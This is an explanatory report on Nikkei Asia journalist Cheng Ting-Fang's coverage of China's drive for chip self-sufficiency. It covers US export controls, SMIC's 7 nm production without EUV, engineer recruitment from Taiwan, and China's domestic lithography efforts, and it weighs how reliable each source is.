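# Cheng Ting-Fang's reporting on China's push for chip self-sufficiency

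## Who is Cheng Ting-Fang, and what background does her reporting on Chinese chips assume?

Cheng Ting-Fang, who also goes by Annie, is chief tech correspondent of Nikkei Asia, the English-language publication of the Japanese media group Nikkei. She works mainly from Taipei and covers semiconductors and the companies that supply the electronics industry. Since at least 2018 she has reported on China's attempt to make advanced chips at home and the United States' attempt to slow it. Artificial intelligence has made both efforts more important, because AI systems run on large numbers of advanced processors. China has depended on foreign companies for those processors and for the machines that make them.

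Cheng shares the byline on many of her stories with Lauly Li, who also reports from Taiwan. Cheng's speaker biography, Terrapinn's *Ting-Fang Cheng* (2026), lists reporting across China, Taiwan, Europe, Southeast Asia and the United States.

Several of her prizes are for work on this subject. The Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), which runs a leading regional journalism competition, gave a 2019 scoop award to "A milestone in China's chipmaking plan", published in the Nikkei Asian Review (now Nikkei Asia). SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2019) credits only the publication, but Obe's *Nikkei Asian Review wins 3 top prizes at SOPA awards* (2019) includes a photograph of Cheng collecting the prize with her colleague Michelle Chan. In 2022 Cheng and Li won a silver medal from the World Association of News Publishers for a feature on Beijing's secret efforts to build up chipmaking champions.

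The same year, they shared the Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade with Kim Jaewon for three stories on global supply chains. One used the parts of an iPhone 13 to explain the shortages of the pandemic years. *Nikkei Asia captures international business reporting prize* (Peel, 2022) traces the shortages to before COVID-19, when Chinese companies stockpiled chips in response to US sanctions.

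Cheng and Li's series "China's tech industry fights back" won SOPA's 2025 technology prize. Its most relevant story, "Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess", described how the telecoms company Huawei had supported little-known Chinese suppliers after being put on a US blacklist. The other two stories covered undersea cables and phone screens, according to Nikkei Asia (2025). The Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), an American association, later honored three Nikkei Asia stories in a winning entry for 2025, including Cheng and Li's "China's state-backed labs provide a lifeline for U.S.-blacklisted chip suppliers". Such prizes are good evidence of how other journalists rate the work, but much weaker evidence that a given unnamed source was right.

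### How a chip gets made

An advanced chip passes through several companies, starting with a designer. HiSilicon, an arm of Huawei, designs Huawei's phone chips and AI processors, much as Nvidia designs its own chips. HiSilicon then needs a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC in Taiwan is the world's largest foundry, and SMIC is China's largest.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon on which it makes many chips at once. Machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. The foundry repeats this cycle dozens of times, building up transistors and then the wiring between them. Afterward a packaging company cuts the wafer apart and mounts each chip in a casing with electrical connections. AI processors need advanced packaging, which joins them to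 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that can supply data fast enough.

Foundries call each generation of their technology a node and give it a number in nanometers (nm), or billionths of a meter. A smaller number means denser chips, which usually run faster or use less power. The number no longer measures any one feature. On a typical 7 nm chip, the closest wires are about 40 nm apart, center to center.

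Some chips on every wafer fail. The share that work is called the yield, and it matters as much as the number of wafers a factory can process. Suppose a finished wafer costs $10,000 and holds 100 chips. At a yield of 80%, each working chip costs $125, and at 20% it costs $500. So a report that a foundry "can make" a 7 nm chip doesn't show how many it can make, or at what price.

Lithography, the step that projects the pattern, does most to limit how small the features can be. A standard formula gives the finest detail a machine can print in one exposure:

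smallest feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. The best, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an aperture of 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and the standard models have an aperture of 0.33. Dividing wavelength by aperture gives 143 nm for immersion DUV and 41 nm for EUV, so for the same k an EUV machine prints detail about three and a half times finer.

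A foundry without EUV can still print details smaller than the DUV limit through multiple patterning, which builds one fine pattern from several rounds of coarser printing and etching. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* reports that this makes details two or four times smaller but adds complexity and slows production. Each extra round can also introduce defects, which tends to lower yield.

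Only three companies make advanced lithography machines commercially: Canon and Nikon of Japan, and ASML of the Netherlands. Only ASML sells EUV machines, which are difficult to build. *Can China build its own ASML?*, which Cheng, Li and Shunsuke Tabeta wrote for Nikkei Asia in July 2025, describes how they work. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin every second to produce the light, and the whole process has to run in a vacuum because air absorbs that light. ASML shipped its first sample machines in 2006, but it took until 2019 for TSMC and Samsung to be using the technology for their most advanced chips.

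### What the United States blocked, 2019 to 2024

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist of companies that cannot receive controlled US technology without a license. This restricted Huawei's direct purchases from the US. MERICS's *Semiconductors*, an overview by a German research institute on China, counts 33 US-based companies among Huawei's 92 core suppliers. But HiSilicon could still design chips and have TSMC make them, since chips made in Taiwan generally fell outside the rule.

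Washington closed that route in May 2020 by extending its authority to chips that foreign factories make to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. Every leading foundry uses such equipment, so TSMC now needed a US license to serve HiSilicon. It stopped shipping to Huawei that September, which left Huawei's designers without the foundry that had made their best chips.

SMIC was the obvious replacement, but the US added it to the Entity List too in December 2020. American officials would refuse licenses by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge other applications case by case. Many chipmaking tools work for both older and newer nodes, so SMIC could still buy a good deal of equipment. It had no EUV machine, however. Nikkei Asia reported that US pressure had blocked ASML's first shipment of one to SMIC in 2019.

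The October 2022 rules applied to all of China rather than to named companies. They blocked sales of AI chips above set performance levels. They also blocked sales of American tools to Chinese factories making advanced memory, or processors at roughly 14 nm or below, and barred Americans from supporting such factories without a license. Washington tightened the rules a year later, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking tools.

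In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. Chinese companies had until then been able to buy it from abroad for their own AI processors. The same package covered two dozen more types of chipmaking tool and put 140 more entities on the blacklist. Many were Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company backed by Huawei. By then the United States was targeting the Chinese companies that might one day replace American, Dutch and Japanese equipment, as well as China's chips.

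### How Cheng reports, and what a reader can check

Cheng described her working conditions in a September 2022 panel that SOPA published in its *Media Insiders Series* (2022). She used to travel to trade fairs in China and meet people there, but China's COVID rules had ended that, and she was relying on company announcements and old contacts. Some of them would not discuss sensitive matters on the messaging service WeChat, and some also distrusted Microsoft Teams but did not want to install anything else. She said finding new sources among strangers in China was "extremely difficult". She could hope that someone she already knew would take a job at a Chinese company on her beat.

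Her advantage was that Taiwanese, Japanese, American and Singaporean companies supply Chinese factories, and these suppliers' managers are easier to reach. She told the panel that her approach was to dig into who does business with whom. This probably shapes what she can learn. A supplier knows what a factory orders and when a production line runs into trouble, but is less likely to know the factory's overall yield or what officials in Beijing intend.

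The July 2025 lithography investigation contains every kind of evidence she normally uses. Its boldest claims come from unnamed sources. Two people "with knowledge of the matter" told Nikkei Asia that Huawei, SiCarrier and a small Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng, were jointly developing China's first immersion DUV machine. Supply-chain executives said that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT had lost significant yield by using domestic equipment. Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and SiCarrier did not respond to requests for comment. Readers can see how many sources support such a claim and how the reporters describe them, but have to trust the reporters' judgment about whether those sources were well placed or had ulterior motives.

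The quality of the evidence varies even within one story. An executive at a Chinese equipment maker described seeing a lithography machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established producer, at a customer's plant. The customer told him it had been there a year and still did not work properly. The anecdote is useful, but it is a secondhand account of one machine from someone in the same industry as SMEE, so it is a poor basis for judging SMEE's whole output.

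In September 2025, two months after the story, MERICS recorded that SMIC had begun testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng. This makes the earlier account of the project much more credible, though it does not establish how large Huawei's role was.

Repetition by other outlets does less to confirm a report. In May 2018 Nikkei reported that SMIC had ordered a $120 million EUV machine. The Dutch newspaper Financieele Dagblad repeated the claim, and DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (2018) cited the Dutch paper, adding that ASML never identifies its customers. All three reports therefore traced back to Nikkei. The Financial Times calls for similar care as a second source because the Nikkei group owns it.

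Nikkei Asia used Chinese customs data to calculate that China's chipmakers bought nearly $34 billion of equipment from Japan between 2020 and 2024. Anyone can recalculate the total because the data are public, but it is harder to verify that the buyers were Chinese chipmakers. The data show the type of goods and the country of origin but not the buyer, so the total may include machines for factories that foreign companies run in China.

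Company accounts are firmer still, because auditors stand behind most of the numbers. The investigation put ASML's 2024 sales to China at €8.92 billion, or 41% of its system sales, which implies a total of about €21.8 billion that can be checked against ASML's annual report. It also found that the combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers had grown 473% since 2019. But revenue shows only that customers are buying. One Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei Asia that most domestic tools still fell short of leading foreign ones and that chipmakers had "no choice" but to use them.

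Readers can look up a named expert's record and interests. Lin Burn-Jeng, who told Nikkei Asia that competitive lithography takes more than money, is a leading authority on the subject and a former TSMC executive. But even experts can only forecast China's future. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, thought China would make some progress in five, ten or fifteen years, and added, "We don't really know."

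Cheng gives her own opinions less often, and the 2022 panel is the best place to find them. Speaking a month before the October rules, she said that US restrictions would "definitely" slow China's technology. She doubted that cutting off access was wise in the long run, because the United States might lose sight of what its competitor was doing. She compared China to a country that can no longer buy milk and has to learn everything from breeding cows to delivering the bottles. She thought the restrictions were showing China where it was vulnerable and giving obscure local suppliers their first real customers, although patching all the holes would take "a really long time".

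The moderator also asked her about reports that SMIC was already mass-producing 7 nm chips. She accepted that SMIC could make them, after a consultancy had found one in a cryptocurrency-mining machine. But she thought the production quality was probably still very low and would not call it mass production.

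## How did SMIC come to make 7 nm chips, and how much did Taiwanese engineers matter?

In August 2020 Nikkei Asian Review reported that two little-known Chinese chip projects, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) and Quanxin Integrated Circuit Manufacturing (QXIC) in Jinan, had hired more than 100 veteran engineers and managers from TSMC since the previous year. Each had taken on more than 50 former TSMC employees and had a former TSMC executive in charge. Both had government backing and hoped to make 14 nm and 12 nm chips, two to three generations behind TSMC but level with the best in China. Cheng's part in the report is unclear, because the copy that the Chinese business magazine Caixin republished, *Over 100 TSMC Engineers Poached by Chinese Mainland Rivals* (2020), credits Lauly Li with additional reporting but names no lead writer.

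One source told Nikkei that HSMC's best offers reached 2 to 2.5 times TSMC's pay, including bonuses. A headhunter said Chinese projects had once welcomed people from all kinds of chip companies but now wanted only those from industry leaders, especially TSMC. The article also repeated an earlier Nikkei figure that Taiwan as a whole had lost more than 3,000 chip engineers to China, but this figure doesn't show how many of them had worked on advanced nodes.

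TSMC replied that fewer than 5% of its employees left each year and that it would take "appropriate actions" to protect its intellectual property. Nikkei's sources described a more worried company that had asked equipment makers to renew a pledge not to sell the Chinese projects tools customized for TSMC. This suggests TSMC thought some of its know-how was in those tools, and that an engineer who left would be less useful without them.

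### How HSMC failed

HSMC never made a chip. It had planned to spend 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion), but a government report in July 2020 found that 112.3 billion yuan of that had not arrived, according to Caixin's *Chief Executive Quits Troubled $18.5 Billion Chinese Chip Champ* (2020). Its largest shareholder was a company that was two weeks old when it founded HSMC, and neither of that company's founders had any known experience with chips. One of them later set up QXIC. A contractor sued HSMC over 51 million yuan in unpaid bills, and a court seized more than half of the company's land, according to SupChina's *How China’s would-be silicon savior became a debt-ridden disappointment* (2020). HSMC also mortgaged its new ASML lithography machine for a 581 million yuan loan.

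An executive told Caixin that most of the other equipment HSMC had ordered never arrived because of payment problems (*Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ*, 2021). The local government took over the company in November 2020, and in February 2021 HSMC told its remaining staff to resign.

Nikkei's August report had mentioned the shortage of money and an investor from the property business who did not understand chipmaking. It had also mentioned rumors that HSMC's chief executive, Chiang Shang-yi, was thinking of leaving, which the company dismissed as speculation. But Chiang, a former co-chief operating officer of TSMC, had already resigned in July, according to a lawyer's statement that Caixin saw later. He told EE Times that "investors ran short of cash" and that he "got caught by surprise," as Patterson (2020) reported in *China TSMC Rival HSMC Runs Out of Cash,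 Ex-CEO Says*.

HSMC had enough talent. Caixin's *Idle Cranes, Unfinished Buildings Are All That’s Left in China’s Former Field* (2021) reports that it had 400 or 500 employees at its peak, so TSMC veterans probably made up at least a tenth of the staff. But they never had a working factory, so we can't tell how much of TSMC's know-how they could have passed on. The episode does show that a company can pay double for experienced people and still get nothing from them if it can't also pay for the building and the machines.

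### SMIC under Liang Mong-Song

SMIC already had working factories, state support and customers, including Huawei's HiSilicon. An industry source told Caixin that SMIC had about ten ASML machines like the one at HSMC, which Wuhan officials had boasted was the only one in mainland China capable of making 7 nm chips.

SMIC had also drawn on Taiwanese experience from the start. Richard Chang, a Taiwanese executive, founded it in 2000 and hired a team of engineers from TSMC, according to Verdict. In 2017, it was still working on 28 nm. So hiring a founding team from TSMC had not been enough to keep SMIC close to the frontier, even though it had a real factory.

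SMIC progressed faster under Liang Mong-Song, who became co-chief executive in 2017. Liang had been a senior research manager at TSMC until 2008 and later helped Samsung jump from 28 nm to 14 nm. TSMC sued him over the move to Samsung. It did not convince the court that he had leaked secrets, but it got him barred from working for Samsung until 2016. Zafar reports in *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* that Liang brought 200 engineers from Samsung to SMIC.

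The most detailed account of Liang's work at SMIC comes from a resignation letter that circulated in Chinese media in December 2020. SMIC had decided to make Chiang, who had by then left HSMC, its vice chairman, and Liang was angry that nobody had consulted him. He wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had completed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, a job that takes most companies more than ten. He said trial production at 7 nm would start in April 2021. Work on 5 nm and 3 nm had also begun, he wrote, but full development would have to wait for an EUV machine.

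SMIC said at the time that it was still trying to find out what Liang intended, according to Bloomberg's *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020). He withdrew the resignation and stayed on as co-chief executive. Liang was arguing for his own importance in the letter, so his account of who deserves the credit should be discounted somewhat. But his main technical claim has held up, since outside analysts had found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine by July 2022.

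Liang probably sped SMIC up a great deal, but he can't have brought TSMC's 7 nm process, because he left TSMC about a decade before it was making 7 nm chips in large numbers. He brought experience of leading this kind of development at two of the world's best chipmakers. Engineers who left TSMC or Samsung later may have supplied more recent details. Most of the 2,000 people doing the work were presumably already at SMIC or trained there. No one has published evidence showing how long SMIC would have taken without him.

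Liang's experience still seems to matter inside the company. SMIC first made its 7 nm-like chips in Shanghai. When it set out to repeat the approach at its Beijing plants, Liang was the top technical adviser, according to three people cited in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which has no individual byline. If SMIC needs its most senior engineer to copy a process between its own plants, moving one between rival companies would be much harder.

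Taiwan's authorities think the hiring has continued and that some of it is illegal. In March 2025 the justice ministry's investigation bureau sent 180 people to raid 11 companies it suspected of poaching engineers for China. They searched 34 premises and interviewed 90 people. The bureau said SMIC, one of the suspects, had set up a subsidiary near TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu and passed it off as a Samoan company. SMIC did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Blanchard, 2025, *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*). The bureau had investigated more than 100 such cases since 2020. These are suspicions rather than convictions, and the number of cases doesn't show how many engineers left or what they knew.

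### Why SMIC has no EUV machine

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018. Nikkei was the first to report, on November 6, 2019, that ASML had put the delivery on hold. Three people close to the matter said the machine, due by the end of that year, was now "pending later notice". One of them said ASML did not want to upset the US government. Nikkei could not establish whether American pressure had caused the delay or whether ASML was waiting for a new Dutch export permit, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *ASML chip tool delivery to China delayed amid US ire* (2019). The copy of the article used here shows no byline.

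ASML insisted on the second explanation. A spokeswoman said in South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports* that the company needed a license and had applied for one. Reuters then reported in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* why the license had not come. Washington could have blocked the sale itself if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, but the US Commerce Department checked and found that they did not. So American officials lobbied the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale, and during a White House visit in July 2019 officials gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The license had expired on June 30, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The article credits Nikkei with the first report of the delay, which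 Reuters confirmed and extended through its own reporting.

### Making 7 nm chips with DUV

Without EUV, SMIC had to rely on DUV machines and multiple patterning. The resolution formula, k times wavelength divided by numerical aperture, gives the smallest half-pitch this approach can print. The half-pitch is half the distance from the center of one line to the center of the next.

A very good factory might get k down to about 0.28, which gives:

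DUV: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 11 nm

Doubling these gives a distance between neighboring lines of about 80 nm for DUV and 23 nm for EUV. The closest wires of a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart, so EUV can print them in one exposure but DUV can't.

One common form of multiple patterning gets around this by using the sides of each printed line. The factory prints lines 80 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls of film for each one. These walls are 40 nm apart and serve as the template for etching the layer below. The factory can repeat the process to get lines 20 nm apart, which is called self-aligned quadruple patterning.

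On paper, then, two rounds can give a DUV machine finer patterns than the 23 nm of a single EUV exposure. But every round adds deposition and etching, and the factory needs further exposures to cut the long parallel lines into useful shapes. *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, from the Washington research center CSIS, estimates that SMIC's process may use the DUV machine three or four times where a coarser pattern would need one pass. A machine that has to expose each wafer three times gets through about a third as many wafers, which is a serious problem for a company that can't freely buy more machines.

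Small losses also multiply. If each extra step spared 99% of the chips, only 74% would survive 30 extra steps (0.99 to the power of 30). The walls in the template also depend on the thickness of the film and the width of the original lines, so a tiny error in either makes the spacing uneven across the chip.

James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm products without EUV before SMIC did. Engineers in Taiwan had therefore already solved the problem with the same type of machine that SMIC owned, which helps explain why SMIC would want to hire them.

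### What the Kirin 9000S showed

In September 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, examined the Kirin 9000S processor in Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone. It concluded that SMIC had made the chip using N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process. Credit for this discovery belongs to TechInsights and Bloomberg News, not to Cheng or Nikkei.

TechInsights had measured the spacing of the chip's transistor gates, of the thin silicon fins that carry the current, and of its lowest wires. These distances were smaller than on SMIC's 14 nm chips but larger than on 5 nm ones. The chip measured 107 mm², close to the 105 mm² of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei at 5 nm before the sanctions, but SMIC could not pack the transistors as densely.

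A teardown is very good evidence of which process a foundry used, and it doesn't rely on anonymous sources. But the chip in the phone is one that worked, so a teardown can't show how many others SMIC threw away. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 600 chips of this size. SMIC would get about 90 working chips from each wafer at a yield of 15%, the low figure that CSIS mentioned, and about 450 at 75%. A teardown also can't show how many wafers SMIC was processing. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that month that there was "no evidence" China could make such chips at scale.

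CSIS expected 7 nm production with DUV to be unprofitable and unsustainable in the long run. Huawei has nevertheless kept releasing phones with SMIC's chips. This rules out the most pessimistic forecasts, but it doesn't prove that yields are good, because the Chinese state can cover losses that an ordinary company could not. Nikkei's later reporting is more useful on yields because it draws on people who work with SMIC, who know things that can't be learned by examining the chips under a microscope. One of them told Nikkei Asia that SMIC had made 7 nm-like chips for some years and that "the key bottleneck is still the quality and quantity of the output".

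### N+3 and the Kirin 9030

SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei's latest Ascend AI chips use it too. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, still well short of commercial 5 nm. That makes "five-nanometer-like", as some of Nikkei's sources call it, a generous description. A TechInsights analyst quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* also expected "significant yield challenges".

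In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research company that competes with TechInsights, published its own teardown and came to a similar view. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, compared the chip with one that TSMC had made on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. A Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), gives densities of 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter for N+3, 107.7 million for N6, and about 138 million for TSMC's 5 nm process. N+3 is therefore much closer to N6.

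The same teardown shows that SMIC used multiple patterning. The fins are about 32 nm apart, and Ahmad and Wagner deduced that SMIC had printed lines 128 nm apart and then doubled their number twice. The closest wires are 32.5 nm apart. Doubling once would have meant printing lines 65 nm apart, which is below the DUV limit of about 80 nm, so SMIC needed quadruple patterning for the wires too. The grooves that hold the wires have visibly sloping sides, which 虎嗅网 presents as a drawback of working without EUV.

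These wires are closer together than the 36 nm on Intel's latest process, 18A, but that doesn't put SMIC ahead of Intel. Intel moved the power supply to the back of the chip, which let it space out the wires on the front and make them more easily.

The Kirin 9030 does much worse on energy use. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster than Huawei's main core at integer arithmetic and draws 1 watt, while Huawei's draws 4.5. That makes Apple's core more than five times as efficient. Apple benefits from TSMC's newer nodes, but Ahmad and Wagner also blame Huawei's core designs, so SMIC isn't responsible for the whole gap. They found the Kirin 9030 performs about as well overall as the best Android phones of three years earlier.

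SMIC may now be passing on its know-how. According to 虎嗅网, it has licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. One of Nikkei's sources says Huawei has also given Hua Hong technical help. If so, Chinese companies have less need to recruit in Taiwan to reach 7 nm, though they would still want people who have worked on newer processes.

### Huawei's plan to catch up by stacking

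In May 2026 Huawei said it had found a way to narrow the gap with TSMC without EUV. Its chip chief, He Tingbo, announced a design method called LogicFolding, which splits a processor into layers and stacks them so that signals travel shorter distances. She said Huawei would make 1.4 nm chips by 2031, while TSMC plans to do so in 2028. Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put the existing gap at about five years, so Huawei was in effect promising to cut it to three.

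Huawei's target is a number of transistors per square millimeter of the finished package, counted across every layer in the stack. Foundries usually count a single layer, so the target is not directly comparable with their density figures. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* notes that SemiAnalysis was cautious about Huawei's claims for this reason.

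The first LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out that fall. Bùi reported in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the Chinese video channel Geekerwan took the chip apart and found two layers bonded together. The computing layer appears to use N+3 and the memory cache layer N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Huawei says the design raised density by 55%, from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimeter, and cut the power use of the main CPU cores by 41% at equal performance.

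If Huawei counted both layers over the area of one, as its roadmap does, then the new chip has only about 119 million transistors per square millimeter of silicon. Stacking the layers fits more transistors into the same space in the phone but uses twice as much silicon, so SMIC has to process more wafers for every phone. Both layers also have to work. If 70% of each kind worked and SMIC bonded them without testing them first, only 49% of the pairs would work.

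The brokerage Bernstein called Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro an underrated breakthrough and estimated it had cut the company's lag behind Apple in mobile chips from about four years to three, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Bernstein also said yield and heat were still problems for mass-producing stacked chips. Huawei has so far put the chip only in the Mate 90 Pro Max and the models above it, which one analyst of the teardown images took as a sign that the yield of finished packages may still be low.

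## How far has China replaced foreign chipmaking suppliers?

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with foreign machines that it bought before export controls tightened. The United States and its allies can therefore slow SMIC down by withholding new machines, spare parts or repairs. Nikkei has followed China's attempt to end this dependence since at least 2021, when it reported on a memory company that was trying to trace every screw in its factory.

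### The audit at YMTC

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and computers. In spring 2021 the US had not blacklisted YMTC, but the company was preparing in case it did. Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war* reported that more than 800 people, including staff from local suppliers, had spent two years working full time to find alternatives to American technology. The republished copy names no reporters, but its headline and subject match those of the feature that won Cheng and Li a silver medal in 2022.

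YMTC wanted to know the origin of everything on its production lines, down to the parts inside its suppliers' machines. It scored each supplier for geopolitical risk, counting American parts as the riskiest, followed by Japanese, European and Chinese ones. It sent engineers to suppliers' plants to check that the suppliers had told the truth, and asked the suppliers to work out how to buy from elsewhere. Senior managers wanted a "Plan B" production line free from US control.

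Fully replacing foreign suppliers was still a long way off. People briefed on the audit told Nikkei that high-end lenses, precision bearings, vacuum chambers, motors and programmable chips all still came from the US, Japan and Europe. Meanwhile, YMTC kept building production lines with American equipment. YMTC declined Nikkei's interview requests, so the account rests on unnamed sources. But an audit like this involves many suppliers, and they are the people Cheng is best placed to reach.

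A Chinese chip executive also described an unwritten rule that at least 30% of the tools in any new or expanded plant must come from local vendors. This account leaves unclear who enforced the rule, and whether the 30% referred to the number of tools or the amount spent on them. The figure seems to have risen since. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* puts Beijing's informal target for new plants at 50%, and reports that YMTC's third Wuhan plant has already passed it.

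YMTC needed the preparation when the US blacklisted it in 2022. The blacklisting cut it off from new American equipment and from servicing for the machines it already had, according to Paul Triolo's essay on China's chip industry, *Innovation under Pressure* (2026).

### Huawei's task forces

Huawei sends its own engineers to help its suppliers improve, Cheng and Li reported in *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* (Nikkei Asia, December 2024). Industry managers told them that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and KLA. These engineers sit in on partners' technical meetings and help solve problems in development and production.

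In about 2022, HiSilicon sent a team to SJ Semiconductor, a chip packager in Jiangyin, to improve the packaging of Huawei's AI processors. By late 2024, SJ could offer a viable alternative to TSMC's packaging, with a peak capacity about one-tenth as large. SiEn, a chipmaker in Qingdao, had built two more plants during two years of help from Huawei and was running test production at 14 nm. SwaySure, a memory maker in Shenzhen, had developed technology similar to that of Taiwan's Nanya, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM (the working memory in computers). SwaySure was also exploring high-bandwidth memory.

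HSMC hired TSMC veterans but never had a working factory for them. Huawei's engineers went to companies that already had plants, so they had a much better chance of being useful. Still, the evidence of what they achieved is weaker than that on SMIC's chips. Huawei and its three partners did not respond to Nikkei, and the story cites no teardown of the partners' products. A company can also run test production for years without selling much.

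Triolo estimates that Huawei's network includes roughly 2,000 companies across the chip supply chain, plus about 30 organizations working on advanced lithography. He says other chip companies are wary of Huawei's growing dominance and the industry ministry thinks it has too much influence. Huawei is building its own advanced chip plants in Shenzhen and might eventually move most of its production there from SMIC. Outsiders would then know less about China's best chipmaking, because SMIC publishes accounts as a listed company, while Huawei's plants are much more secretive.

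### Why lithography is behind everything else

Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers had replaced some of their foreign tools for etching, deposition, polishing and measurement by July 2025. Cheng, Li and Tabeta found that China had a potential challenger to the global leaders in every chipmaking step except lithography. Naura, which makes a wide range of tools, had become the world's sixth-largest chip equipment company.

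Chinese companies that could challenge foreign suppliers may still have a small share of the market. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies hold more than 80% of the domestic market for machines that strip off the light-sensitive coating, and 50% to 60% for etching at older nodes. Their share is 20% to 30% in thin-film deposition and below 5% in lithography.

Chipmakers have helped local toolmakers improve. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the data and settings from their foreign machines so that Chinese vendors can fine-tune their own. Several executives said Chinese companies also buy foreign tools just to study how they are put together. But a new etching or deposition tool usually needs 18 to 24 months of testing before a leading factory relies on it. In May 2026 Richard Chang, SMIC's founder, and Gerald Yin, the head of the toolmaker AMEC, went on state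 television to ask factories to give domestic machines more of a chance. Chang suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers. Many factories probably still avoid Chinese tools when they can, or the two men would not have needed to make this appeal.

Lithography is harder partly because so many different technologies have to work together. In ASML's newest EUV machine, the stage that holds the wafer positions it to within a nanometer and corrects itself 20,000 times a second. The optics contain about 65,000 parts and take Zeiss, ASML's German partner, a year to make. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said people who work on the light source often have no idea how the optics work.

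In a 2026 article, leading Chinese chip executives called for a national effort to build "China's ASML". They wrote that China had made breakthroughs in EUV lasers, stages and optics but still struggled to integrate them, according to TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026). They said one of ASML's EUV machines contains more than 100,000 components from around 5,000 suppliers.

DUV machines are simpler than EUV machines, but they still have to line up each new pattern with the ones already on the wafer. Multiple patterning leaves even less room for error. So a machine that prints fine lines in a demonstration may not align them accurately enough to make 7 nm chips.

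The toolmaker SMEE has worked on lithography for more than two decades, and its established machine can make 90 nm chips. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, SMEE does best in i-line machines, an older type for simple chips, but has only 4% of the world market for them. Some years ago SMEE also announced a 28 nm-class machine, which a state-backed shareholder group had made public first. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough* noted that nobody knew when SMEE could make it in volume. In July 2025 Nikkei still described 28 nm as a goal for SMEE.

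SiCarrier, founded in 2021, is developing many kinds of chipmaking tools with Huawei's support. Its affiliate Yuliangsheng built the immersion DUV machine that SMIC began testing in 2025. Tom's Hardware compares this machine to a model ASML introduced in 2008, and reports that SMIC hopes to use it for 28 nm chips in 2027. The site considers making chips below 10 nm with purely domestic equipment unlikely before 2030.

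### The domestic lithography machines of 2026

In late July 2026, news outlets around the world reported that China had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. The original source was The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, published on July 27. It reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Two people said the first machines would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

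Reuters then found its own source, who named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that its machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's. This account, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), independently supports the claim that production had started. The figures of five and 20 machines still come only from The Information.

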